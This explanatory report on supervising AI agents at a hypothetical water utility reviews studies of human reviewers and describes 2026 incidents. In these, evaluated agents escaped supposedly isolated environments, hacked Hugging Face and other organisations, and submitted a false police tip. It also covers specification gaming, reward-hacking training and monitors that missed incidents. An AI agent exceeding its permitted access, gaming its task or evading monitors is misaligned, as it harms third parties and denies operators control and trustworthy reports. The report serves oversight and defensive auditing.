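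Dissanayake and colleagues tested 36 people with at least basic programming skills on tasks closer to real work. Each person completed six tasks with an AI agent that wrote the code. In two of the tasks, the code had a defect but still passed the checks the researchers supplied. The researchers had told participants that these checks covered only basic functions.

In the first round, participants fixed the hidden defect in 10 of 36 cases. After seeing their results, they fixed 18 of 35 in the second round. Some of the improvement may have come from practice. In 79 per cent of the cases where they missed a defect, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 on those where they didn't. Better programmers caught more defects, but people with more experience of AI agents did no better than those with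 less.

The way a company presents a request also matters. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) had 80 volunteers make 960 decisions about an agent's requests, half of them unsafe. In one scenario, the user had told the agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent later asked to send the auditor a file that had an ordinary name but was built from the full invoices. The request looked harmless to anyone who didn't know where the file had come from.

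| What reviewers saw | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Details, the user's instructions and a log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the likely result | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

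Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The further gain from organising it was small and could be due to chance. Even reviewers who saw only a short description took longer than the 12 seconds available in the invented company, and they approved more than half of the unsafe requests. At 33.2 seconds per request, the company would need at least 12 reviewers instead of four. The volunteers also knew nothing about the organisations in the scenarios, and unsafe requests were far more common than they would be in practice. Hossain and colleagues warn that when violations are rare, habituation becomes the main danger.

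Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each tester's session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a plainly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6 per cent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent when the command appeared early in a session and about 5 per cent when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. A reviewer in the invented company would pass the 50-prompt mark in the first ten minutes of a shift.

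An automated check that Anthropic was about to make the default blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. The testers refused only six commands that the automated check would have allowed, so combining the two would have raised the total to just under 90 per cent. Anthropic had an interest in this result. The testers were also working in an artificial environment with none of their own projects at risk, and an engineer whose own town relies on the water plant might well read more carefully. Still, a company that believes its reviewers do much better should be able to produce evidence.

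People may also supervise differently as they gain experience. New users of Claude Code let the agent run without any approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. The Singapore Consensus reports that experienced users use automatic approval more often but also interrupt more often. Interrupting an agent can be a better use of attention than approving every step, but it depends on someone watching at the right moment.

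### Must a person always be involved?

Two US officials disagreed about how closely people should supervise AI tools at a Washington conference on 21 October 2026 (MeriTalk, 2026). Ajay Phogat, who advises the chief information officer of Customs and Border Protection, said the "human has always to be in the loop". Rudolf Rojas, a security lead at the Department of Agriculture, questioned whether agencies could keep a person involved at every step, given cutbacks and limited contract support. He preferred to let the tools do the work and report back, while restricting their privileges and monitoring them continuously.

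They may have meant different things by "in the loop". A person can be in the loop by approving every action, by approving the plan, or by being able to stop the agent, and MeriTalk doesn't say which Phogat meant. If he meant approving every action, his agency can run only as many agents as its reviewers can keep up with. That may be a reasonable limit for deciding whether to detain someone at a border, but it is hard to justify for sorting email.

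Rojas is right about the arithmetic, but his proposal also needs staff to read the agents' reports and review the monitoring. An agency that can't afford people to approve actions may not be able to afford people for this work either. His restrictions on privileges are the stronger part of the proposal because they work even when nobody is monitoring the agents.

### What can take the place of a reader?

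A hard limit, such as a maximum dose in the pump controller, works at any speed and without fatigue, but it doesn't account for the particular case. A dose can be within the limit and still be wrong for January conditions. After a flood, the plant may need to exceed the limit, so someone must be able to override it.

More elaborate limits can account for some of the context. Hossain and colleagues tested a monitor that traced the source of an agent's data and blocked actions that broke the user's instructions. In 120 attack runs for each of two agents, it cut the number of runs with harmful actions from 52 to 6 for one agent and from 58 to 7 for the other, while slightly reducing the legitimate work they completed. But when part of the activity record was missing, the monitor blocked so much that the agents completed only 77 per cent of their legitimate tasks. A utility whose old systems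 keep patchy logs should expect a completion rate closer to that 77 per cent.

Anthropic's automated check uses an AI model to judge each action, which makes it more flexible than a fixed limit but less predictable. In an earlier test on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, the check missed 17 per cent. In those misses, it usually identified the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had agreed to. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, and those changes matter most at a water company.

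Making actions reversible lets a company correct mistakes. For example, the maintenance system could save the previous settings before every change and keep deleted files for 30 days. Somebody still has to notice the mistake, so the company needs a human checkpoint later in the process. Some actions also can't be reversed, such as supplying water that people have already drunk or sending customer records to a stranger.

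An enforced delay restores some of the time that slow human work used to provide. The water company could let the agent change three pump stations, then wait four hours for readings before allowing it to change the other 57. This would recover much of the benefit of the engineer's two days of typing. However, the delay is a drawback if the change is a response to contamination, and it achieves nothing if nobody looks at the readings.

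If people review only rare and severe actions, they have time to review them properly. The INFORMS column recommends sorting actions by their consequences and how easily they can be reversed, and requiring a person's confirmation for the worst. The company then loses human review of anything it has sorted wrongly, and of harm that builds up through small steps, like the six increases of 0.4. Reviewers who see two requests a month may also get out of practice, as Bainbridge would have predicted.

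Reviewing a plan before the agent starts also reduces the number of decisions, but the agent may depart from the plan while carrying it out. Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026) uses the term "goal-plan-execution gap" for the difference between what someone asks an agent to do and what it does. An approved plan to "bring station 3 into line with the latest laboratory result" would not have stopped the agent from requesting 4.0 milligrams per litre. The company would do better to combine plan review with a hard limit on the dose.

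These substitutes work best on problems that someone has foreseen. To find others, the water company could pay an engineer to spend an hour a day reading a random selection of the agents' completed work, with the authority to stop an agent if something looks odd. At three minutes each, she would review 20 actions a day. If one action in a hundred had the same fault, she would have an 18 per cent chance of drawing an example on a given day, and a 98 per cent chance over 20 working days. This would be far too slow to prevent a single disastrous change, but it should uncover mistakes that agents make repeatedly.

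### Planting faulty requests

A company can measure how well a checkpoint works by mixing harmless faulty requests with real ones and counting how many of the faulty ones its reviewers stop. Airports do something similar with software that inserts images of weapons into X-rays of passengers' bags.

At the water company, plant engineers would help the testers write about 30 requests, each with a fault that the checkpoint ought to catch. Some faults should be obvious, such as a dose ten times too high, and others should take knowledge of the plant to spot, such as a summer setting in January. The testers would send the requests by the same route as the agents' real ones, so that the format doesn't reveal which are planted. Before starting, they would put a block between the approval system and the pumps and confirm that it works. A safety contact would keep a list of the planted requests in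 case someone reacts to one by shutting down equipment.

A request counts as stopped if a reviewer refuses or questions it before it would have taken effect. The testers should also count how many genuine requests the reviewers refuse during the same period, because a reviewer who rejected everything would otherwise get a perfect score.

The planted requests must be rare. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when they had just seen the agent fail visibly, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task had come in between. The numbers are small, but they suggest that catching one error makes people more alert for a short time. If testers send several faulty requests in a row, or tell reviewers straight away when they have caught one, the result will probably be too favourable. It is fair to tell reviewers that a test will happen in the next three months,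 as long as nobody tells them when.

Suppose the reviewers stop 12 of the 30 requests. The best estimate of their success rate is 40 per cent, but with so few requests the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 23 to 59 per cent. That range is too wide to show whether one reviewer is better than another, but it is enough to show that the company can't rely on the checkpoint alone. The testers should also spread the requests across each shift and compare the first hour with the last, since Anthropic's testers got worse as they went on.

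Asking reviewers how carefully they read cannot replace testing them with planted requests, because the programmers were confident even about code that contained defects. Managers should also promise in advance not to punish anyone for a poor result. A reviewer with 12 seconds per request has little chance of doing well, and reviewers who expect to be blamed will warn one another when they spot a planted request.

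If the result is poor, the company can cut the number of requests, show reviewers more of the history behind each one, or move some decisions to a hard limit. It could also ask reviewers to write down their own expected dose before they see the agent's figure, because people are more likely to agree with an AI system's decision when they see it before forming their own, according to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026). The company should then repeat the test with new requests to see whether the change helped.

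The same method works on a dashboard. Testers could get permission from the authorising official's superior to add a harmless but odd entry to the monitoring results, such as an agent account whose listed owner doesn't exist, and record how many days pass before anyone asks about it.

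## Do agents stay within the task and systems they were given?

People who run conventional software assume it does only what someone configured it to do. If the water company's payroll program started sending requests to the maintenance system, the security team would look for an intruder or a programmer's mistake. If an AI agent sent those requests, another possible explanation is that it sent them as a way to finish its job.

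Suppose Ortiz asks an agent to clear the overdue work orders for pump station 3 by Friday, and one needs a part that nobody stocks. The agent might mark the repair as done, buy a substitute from a seller the company has never used, or look for another system where it can change the due date. Any of these would shorten the overdue list, and Ortiz never prohibited them.

An agent can achieve the literal goal it was given in a way that defeats the goal's purpose, which researchers call specification gaming. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, written with agencies from four other countries, gives the example of an agent told to maximise a system's uptime that disables security updates to avoid restarts.

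Developers can also train such behaviour into a model by accident, because a model rewarded for completing tasks may earn the same reward for cheating. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that agents in one training run increasingly searched for hidden files and probed the limits of their tools, and that training then reinforced this behaviour.

Agents that can't finish a task seem especially likely to go beyond it. In the evaluation behind the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22 per cent), but those tasks made up 93 per cent of the ones agents discussed with one another during the incident. Agents may also spend longer on hard tasks, so the figures don't show whether difficulty or extra time matters more.

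### What the operators believed

During tests that OpenAI believed were isolated, its models reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for answers to the test. They also used accounts on four other services. OpenAI's first statement after these events, on 21 July 2026, still described the tests as running in a "highly isolated environment" (OpenAI, 2026).

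Hugging Face detected and stopped the activity itself, and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI received an alert on 19 July and connected it to the activity the next day. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that OpenAI learned it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and heard that they had already been revoked.

OpenAI's agents first reached the internet on 26 May, 54 days before that alert. One OpenAI team saw signs of this in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not understand what the agents had been doing. OpenAI made repairs and resumed testing, and by 8 July the agents were online again. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warning signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on.

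METR and Redwood Research, two independent research organisations, published an analysis of how the agents collaborated. But OpenAI had asked them to examine only the period from 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The account of the missed warnings in May and June therefore comes mainly from OpenAI.

Starting in April, three Claude models gained unauthorised access to three real organisations during cybersecurity evaluations, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The models had an internet connection because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the partner that built the test environments. Anthropic believed they had none and told them so in their instructions. In the most serious case, a model reached a database containing several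 hundred rows of data from a company with the same name as the fictional target.

Anthropic found these incidents on 23 and 24 July, when OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to search its own records. The two organisations it reached had not noticed them. Trying to open a web page from one of the test machines beforehand would probably have exposed the mistake.

Google was also relying on an evaluation partner when its Gemini model hacked three companies during a test. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) lists this among several such cases from the summer, including one at Meta. *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* (Parnes, 2026) puts the delay in Google's case at about four months.

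In June, an OpenAI agent hacked an Australian Medicare portal. According to Parnes, 84 days passed before Australia was told in September. On 28 July, OpenAI had said its review had so far found nothing else as severe as the Hugging Face intrusion. That may still be true if the portal case was less serious. But the portal's operators didn't know about the review, so it could not prompt them to start their own investigation.

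Operators can wrongly assume that their instructions cover everything important, as a case from Philadelphia shows. On 18 July, during a test on randomly chosen websites, a Claude model found a police form for information about an unsolved homicide and submitted a false tip. Reporter.gr's *Μοντέλο της Anthropic εκτροχιάστηκε και υπέβαλε ψευδή πληροφορία για ανεξιχνίαστη δολοφονία* reports that the model's instructions ruled out logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but did not mention forms.

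Anthropic discovered the fake murder tip on 28 September, 72 days after it was sent, and told the police in the week of 5 October. The police said they had flagged the tip as spam and never passed it to investigators, according to Geo News' *Anthropic discloses fake murder tip to police among new rogue AI incidents* (2026).

### Misconfiguration or misbehaviour?

In July, Anthropic largely treated its incidents as ordinary configuration mistakes that a company could prevent by closing the connection. It called them closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, and said the models had "arguably reasonably" taken real systems for part of the exercise.

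In a later assessment, Anthropic withdrew much of this. It reran the models from points in the recorded sessions with altered evidence. When the evidence made it clearer that Claude Mythos 5 was not in a simulation, the model behaved much as before, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Another model, Opus 4.7, had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise included it. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often.

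Anthropic now attributes the incidents partly to recklessness and to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in ways that justify continuing. It also says it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on Claude's own statements. The most reassuring case also looks weaker. In that case, an internal research model stopped once it concluded that its target was real, but in most of the reruns it kept attacking.

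Anthropic thinks none of this would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. But how an agent responds to such a mistake depends on the model. In a simulated version of one incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that the environment was a simulation, so they might behave differently on a real network.

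Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorised actions at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, after the institute had deliberately given it internet access. A misconfigured connection therefore can't explain this incident either. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that the institute has since begun restricting when agents can go online and adding real-time monitoring to block malicious ones.

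### Six incidents in 141,000 evaluations?

A widely repeated figure from Anthropic's July report suggests that such incidents are very rare. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and reported three incidents, made up of six runs, a rate of about one run in 23,500. Four of the six runs were attempts at the same exercise and affected the same company. Lebanon24's *تحذير أميركي.. ماذا لو خرج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة؟*, which summarises an article sponsored by the security company BeyondTrust, incorrectly gives the figure as six incidents in about 141,000 evaluations.

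That search also missed some transcripts. Anthropic found them in August, and they included a fourth incident, from January, which brought the total to seven runs. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases of similar or worse severity. Many of those transcripts had nothing to do with hacking tests, so dividing seven by 481 million would understate how often these incidents happen in such tests.

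An operator can make better use of these figures by separating two questions:

share of runs with an incident = share in which a way out is open × share of those in which the agent uses it

Claude could have obtained internet access in each of Anthropic's 141,006 runs, but there may have been far fewer in which the connection was open and the agent was stuck on its task. If there were only 20 such runs (an invented number), agents misused the connection in 30 per cent of them. The overall rate would then be low mainly because such runs were rare, and a company whose agents often got stuck with an open connection could expect a much higher rate.

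Hacking incidents are likely to be less frequent in ordinary use. Anthropic had told its models to attack something, run them without its products' usual safeguards, and let each run continue for roughly 10 to 34 hours. It considers the behaviour unlikely when nobody has asked for a cyberattack. It found that the safeguards on its Claude Fable 5 model would have blocked all three main incidents, and those in Claude Code's automatic mode would have blocked two. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* concludes that the company's production safeguards would have flagged the intrusion as unsafe.

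Both companies were judging their own products after the event, though. Safeguards against hacking may do little to stop an agent from marking an unfinished repair as done. The false police tip involved no break-in, and it came from a test in which the model was supposed to visit websites, not attack them. A deployed agent is given access to real systems, so it can do harm without getting past any boundary.

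After the first two disclosures, Lowenstein Sandler's *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents* concluded that two cases in nine days did not establish an industry pattern. More developers have reported incidents since then. Johnson reports that many researchers at AI companies think hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes are possible, but this is a guess. Nobody has a reliable rate of escapes in ordinary deployments, so the water company should not use one in 23,500 in its risk assessment.

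### What official guidance tells operators to assume

The multinational guidance came out just before most of these incidents became public. Edwards (2026), in *US, Allies Issue Joint Guidance on Agentic AI System Security*, reported it on 1 May. Its authors, cybersecurity agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, sort the risks into five categories:

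- Privilege risks come from giving an agent more access than it needs.
- Design and configuration risks come from a poor set-up, such as checking an agent's permissions only when it starts.
- Behaviour risks include specification gaming, deception and actions that nobody foresaw.
- Structural risks arise when an error in one agent or tool spreads to others.
- Accountability risks make it hard to establish why something happened and who must answer for it.

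The categories overlap, and Anthropic's incidents involved at least two of them, configuration and behaviour. The agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. A water company that followed this advice would not let an agent change chlorine doses. Yet the agencies also say in the same document that agents increasingly operate across critical infrastructure and support mission-critical capabilities, so some operators have evidently gone further than the agencies recommend.

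The practices that NIST, NSA and CISA published on 16 October directly address control incidents, in which an agent acting on its own oversteps its operator's limits. Those limits can be "explicit or implicit", so an operator can't dismiss a case like the police tip just because no instruction mentioned forms. A near-miss is an event that falls short of an incident but creates a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

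The agencies tell operators to assume, when designing controls, that agents will "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities", according to the National Law Review. The old assumption about software was almost the opposite. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* describes some of these controls. Operators should let agents contact only approved addresses, through a monitored gateway, and plant canaries, decoys that raise an alarm if an agent touches something outside its bounds.

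After an incident, operators should confirm that containment works before restarting the agents, for example by replaying the incident to see whether the new controls would catch it. This might have helped OpenAI, whose agents were back online within days of its July repairs.

The agencies also warn against relying solely on AI systems to monitor agents. Johnson reports that METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress that leading companies rely almost entirely on such systems because there is too much data for people to read. Anthropic's experience supports the warning, as it found that one set of its new monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's written reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated.

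The definition of a control incident may be hard to apply while one is happening. The BeyondTrust article points out that investigators usually don't know at first whether an agent acted on its own or because of a prompt injection. They have an account, its permissions and a log. The water company should therefore contain the agent the same way in either case and decide what to call the incident afterwards.

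### Does the October guidance leave out the victims?

Parnes, who co-founded a security company, objects that the October practices are written for AI laboratories and leave out the organisations their agents may harm. He is right that the practices are mainly for developers.

The agencies ask developers to notify anyone whose systems an agent compromised or exploited, even if that party was not the final target, and to share timelines and transcripts with its responders. But the practices are voluntary, and a developer can't notify anyone about an incident it hasn't noticed. After the Philadelphia case, an official at the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, said immediate disclosure was "not optional", Geo News reports. Disclosure as soon as the developer found the tip would still have been 72 days late.

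NIST may fill part of the gap. It plans to update its general guide to incident response and is considering a section on misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions that cause harm, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. Participants at its May workshop also called for stronger contract terms on incident notification, ExecutiveGov reports. Such terms would help the water company with agents from its own suppliers, but it has no contract with a laboratory whose agent enters its systems by mistake, so it needs to be able to detect that agent itself.

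### Comparing the agent's account with the logs

To test whether an agent stays within its limits, the water company should first find out which systems the agent can reach. It shouldn't rely on the agent's instructions, because Anthropic's instructions were wrong. Someone who did not set up the agent lists the systems it needs. A harmless test program then runs in the agent's place, with the same permissions, and tries to contact systems that are not on the list, such as a server the company owns on the public internet and a spare controller on the plant network.

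A colleague outside the agent's environment records which attempts arrive. If any do, the boundary is not where the company thought it was. If a supplier hosts the agent, the company should ask to run this check itself, and repeat it whenever the company or the supplier changes the set-up.

The company should then compare what the agent reports with what other systems recorded. Parnes recommends treating an agent's account as a claim and keeping the log of the system that received its requests. That log should be stored where the agent can't alter it, and a person should review any differences between the log and the agent's account.

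Suppose the agent reports 205 actions in a week, but the maintenance system, the supplier portal and the network gateway recorded 212. Five of the extra seven are automatic retries. The other two are attempts to open the billing system, and both were blocked. This was probably a near-miss, and the company should find out why the agent tried before the agent reaches a system that doesn't block it. Differences in the other direction matter too, for instance if the agent reports testing a pump but the pump's controller has no record of the test.

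The company should also test the agent on a job it can't properly finish, using a copy of the maintenance system that has no connection to the plant. If the job is the repair that needs an unavailable part, the agent should leave the work order open and tell Ortiz why. Anthropic's research model stopped once and then carried on in most reruns, so one good result proves little, and the company might repeat the job 20 times. The multinational guidance warns that agents may behave differently under evaluation, which is a reason to also compare the logs from ordinary weeks.

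## What do power, water and other physical systems take for granted?

An agent can stay within its task, use the right credential and still make a plant less safe. Engineers designed the plant around assumptions about its networks, equipment and staff, usually before AI agents existed.

### From the chlorine sensor to the office

Engineers commonly describe an industrial site with the Purdue Model, which sorts equipment into levels by how close it is to the physical process. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) uses the same levels to show where AI might fit.

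| Level | What it contains | At the water company |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors and actuators | A chlorine sensor and a dosing pump |
| 1 | Local controllers | A small computer that adjusts the pump until the reading matches the setting |
| 2 | Local supervision | Screens where operators watch a station and change its settings |
| 3 | Site-wide supervision | The maintenance system and a database of past readings |
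| 4 and 5 | Business networks | Email, billing and Ortiz's computer |

The company relies on each boundary for a different kind of protection. A buffer network between the office and the site-wide systems should keep someone with a stolen office password out of the plant. The controllers should accept new settings and programs only from a few approved workstations. At the lowest level, each controller should keep its pump within safe limits, whatever commands it receives from the levels above.

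According to CISA, companies typically use predictive models at levels 0 to 3 and language models at levels 4 and 5. An agent built on a language model will therefore usually work on office systems and affect the pumps through the people and systems in between.

### The control network is separate

Hammer points out in *The Password Was Still the Factory Default* that thirty years ago, people had to walk into a plant to change how it dosed chemicals. Now operators check the plant from home and suppliers log in from other states. SANS, a cybersecurity training organisation, warns that such links often expose a plant long before its owner realises.

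Even a well-guarded boundary needs some openings. The firewall has to let an engineering workstation through to program controllers when needed, so an intruder who takes over the workstation can use the same route.

Suppose the water company closes every route it can find and installs a one-way gateway, which lets readings out of the plant and nothing in. An agent in the office uses those readings to draft new chlorine settings for all 60 pump stations, and an engineer copies them from the agent's spreadsheet onto the control-room screen. A penetration tester would find no network path from the office to the pumps, but the agent's settings still reach them through the engineer. If a doctored report has misled the agent, she will enter the wrong doses, and the gateway can't stop her.

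An auditor can look for routes like this by picking ten recent changes and asking where each number came from.

### Controllers behave predictably

A controller runs the same program over and over, and responds the same way to the same readings and settings. Engineers depend on this when they test a program before using it, as do operators when they learn what normal operation looks like.

An agent can make the process unpredictable without altering the controller's program, by influencing the settings the controller receives. CISA notes that developers usually build some randomness into language models, so the same input doesn't always produce the same response. An agent that recommends a chlorine setting every hour might suggest 1.3 milligrams per litre, then 1.5, then 1.2, for almost identical water. The controller would follow each one exactly, and the chlorine level would swing for no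 reason an operator could see.

Predictive models can be more consistent but may become less accurate when conditions change. For example, a model trained on readings from river water may make poor recommendations after a water company starts pumping from a borehole. The company can check for randomness by giving the agent one day's readings 20 times and comparing its recommendations, but it has to keep comparing recommendations with laboratory results to detect declining accuracy.

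### Safety systems are independent

Many plants have a safety system that shuts down a process when it becomes dangerous. At station 3, a second chlorine sensor might close a valve if the level gets too high. The safety system should have its own sensor, controller and valve, so that a fault in the ordinary controls can't disable it too.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of the two sensors is out of order on one day in 100. If their failures are independent, the share of days on which both are out is

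1/100 × 1/100 = 1/10,000

or about one day in 27 years. Now suppose the company tells an agent to schedule maintenance with as few site visits as possible. It books both sensors for the same visit, and the technician enters the same wrong calibration value in each. If mistakes like this put both sensors out of order on one additional day in 1,000, the company can expect to lose both about once every two and a half years.

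The agent in this example never touches a controller, and neither booking breaks a rule. A human planner could make the same mistake, but one who knew the station would probably know why it had a second sensor. The maintenance system may list it as just another sensor. The company could record which devices back each other up and have the scheduling software block bookings that take both out on the same day.

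The CISA guidance advises that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology. That is sensible, but a manager approving a maintenance schedule may not recognise the approval as a safety decision.

Using the same product family for control and safety can also make the two systems less independent, because one flaw may affect both. NSA's *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026), written with four other US agencies, lists safety controllers among the models attackers are targeting.

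### Staff can run the plant by hand

In November 2023, attackers got into a controller at a water booster station near Aliquippa, Pennsylvania. Hammer reports that the operators took it offline and ran the station by hand. Federal rules require gas pipeline companies to have a rehearsed manual fallback.

An organisation may have a plan for manual operation but be unable to sustain it. In a 2023 SANS survey, 56 per cent of organisations had documented and practised a plan for running industrial systems in a reduced or manual way during a cyber incident. But only 15 per cent of respondents to a SANS survey said they could fully sustain manual operations beyond 48 hours, according to *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure*, a 2026 post on the website The IT Nerd.

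Staffing is one reason to doubt the plans. Hammer says remote connections let two people run a plant that used to need six. If the connections fail, the company may need four more people who know the plant, and it may no longer employ them.

An agent can also erode the skills of the people who remain. Suppose a plant produces 300 alarms in a shift, and an agent ranks them and shows the operator the top 15. This probably helps on an ordinary day, because people miss things in long lists. But after two years, newer operators may never have worked from the full list. They may not know that a low-flow alarm followed by a high-pressure alarm usually means a blocked line. If the agent fails, they will face all 300 alarms with little idea where to start. If the agent is running but ranks those two alarms below the top 15, they won't see them.

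The CISA guidance warns about both problems. It recommends training staff to check an AI system's output by other means, including separate sensors and their own senses. At the water company, an operator could take a sample and test the chlorine by hand.

### Only approved software touches operations

Security teams keep lists of the software they allow in a plant, but staff can easily use an AI tool that isn't on the list. A technician might photograph a fault code, ask a chatbot on his own phone what it means, and follow the advice. The chatbot would then have influenced the repair even though the company's records of its own computers were accurate.

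*From Frontier to Shadow AI* (Baruwal Chhetri, Tariq and colleagues, 2026) argues that infrastructure regulation assumes operators know where their systems begin and end, can see risky activity, can later reconstruct what happened, and can say who was responsible. Unapproved AI use, known as shadow AI, undermines all four assumptions. The company may look compliant while lacking the records to prove it, which the paper calls assurance erosion.

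Thirty-two leaders and managers at 27 Australian operators in communications, energy and water were interviewed between December 2025 and April 2026. Only one organisation reported no unapproved AI use. At the others, staff mainly used public chatbots to draft documents, look things up and write code, and some had uploaded engineering drawings. The interviewees reported no unapproved agents, no safety-critical use and no major incidents.

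The finding about agents is reassuring but limited, because senior staff can report only what they know about. One said that the organisation learned employees had built their own AI search tools only when the employees wanted to share them. The researchers describe their study as the first empirical study of shadow AI in critical infrastructure, and call for comparative and longer-term work.

Suppliers can also add AI to software a company has already approved. Interviewees complained that vendors switched on features or changed models without notice. An approval from last year may therefore cover a product that now behaves differently. CISA notes that some OT devices now come with built-in AI, which may need an internet connection to work.

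Several interviewees thought strict bans would push people onto personal devices, where the company would see even less. An auditor will probably learn more by promising not to punish anyone and asking staff which tools they used last week.

### What official guidance recommends

Nine agencies from seven countries, including CISA, published the December 2025 principles. They ask operators to understand AI's risks, consider whether they need it in OT at all, set up governance and testing, and build in oversight and ways to fail safely. The more specific recommendations include:

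- Send data out of the OT network to the AI system, without giving that system standing access back in.
- Limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved.
- Set thresholds at which the plant returns to conventional automation or manual control.
- Log the AI system's actions under an identity distinct from those of people and other machines.
- Negotiate contracts that let the operator switch off AI features.

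For systems that only make recommendations, the agencies suggest using the plant's existing process for approving changes. At the water company, nobody reads the routine requests that go through that process, so the company would have to fix it before relying on it to catch an agent's mistakes.

The principles are voluntary. Jennifer Ewbank, a former deputy director of the CIA, argues in HSToday's *Agentic AI Expands Critical Infrastructure Attack Surface Beyond Governance* that the US government should set mandatory minimum requirements for agents in critical infrastructure, including human override, logging and isolation. Operators would then have less freedom to postpone the work, but a small utility would need money and staff to comply.

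NIST released a new draft of its general guide to operational technology security on 21 September 2026 and took comments until 30 November. According to *The Cyberattack That Matters Most May Never Steal A File*, an opinion piece in Eurasia Review, the draft stresses that security measures must preserve safety, reliability and performance. The Environmental Protection Agency, which regulates US drinking water, and the Department of Energy signed the August advisory on Siemens controllers. The advisory covers attackers who use AI but gives utilities no rules for using AI themselves.

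### How many AI-assisted attacks have reached physical systems?

Very few confirmed cases are public. In January 2026, during the campaign against Mexican government agencies, the attacker also broke into the office network of a water utility serving Monterrey. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* reports that the attacker had shown no earlier interest in OT. While mapping the network, Claude found a server that connected the office with the plant's systems and classified it as a valuable target. It compiled likely passwords and tried them automatically, but none worked. Dragos found no evidence that the attacker entered the OT network.

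The agencies say attackers targeting Siemens controllers went further, using AI to write scripts that could read and change a controller's memory and disguising the scripts as monitoring tools. The attackers were looking for controllers that were exposed to the internet or poorly protected. The agencies assessed this as reconnaissance and preparation for later disruption, and did not report disruption at any plant.

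Other attacks have affected physical systems with no clear sign that the attackers used AI. TechRadar's *Hackers are using “evolved” capabilities in AI-generated malware* reports a July 2026 attack on operational technology at 30 community water systems in Minnesota, with signs of Iranian involvement, but does not say the attackers used AI. An earlier US advisory described Iranian-affiliated attackers who altered controller files and the information on operators' screens, causing disruption and financial losses. These cases show that plants are vulnerable, but an auditor shouldn't count them as AI attacks.

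Laboratory results are more worrying. *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) describes tests by the contractor Booz Allen in an isolated OT lab. The AI models met every objective in eight scenarios. In one, they moved from a compromised system at the network's edge to the control network in just over 16 minutes.

Frenos tested whether ten models could plan attacks on water and power systems. The three best produced workable plans in roughly 90 per cent of attempts, according to Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts*. But the models worked from information the researchers supplied, and sometimes left out critical steps or assumed access they didn't have. Frenos and Dragos both sell security services, yet Dragos said it was not seeing autonomous AI attacks on infrastructure from real adversaries.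 Its statement is more persuasive because it runs against the company's commercial interest.

There are also few documented cases of plants themselves using agents. Ewbank writes that AI systems already manage energy distribution, but names no utility. CISA's list of applications mixes established uses with potential ones. An auditor therefore needs to check whether a plant has agents.

### When isolating or patching does harm

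In an office, the security team can disconnect a suspicious laptop and give its owner another one. Disconnecting the controller at station 3 is riskier. The pump might keep dosing at the last setting while operators can no longer see the chlorine level, or the controller might stop the pump when it loses contact, leaving the water without disinfectant. The company has to know which will happen before it includes that controller in a preapproved containment plan.

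Losing the ability to monitor a process can be serious even when the controllers still work. Hammer describes a 2020 attack in which ransomware spread from a gas company's office network to its control network and encrypted the systems operators used to watch the process, but did not affect the controllers.

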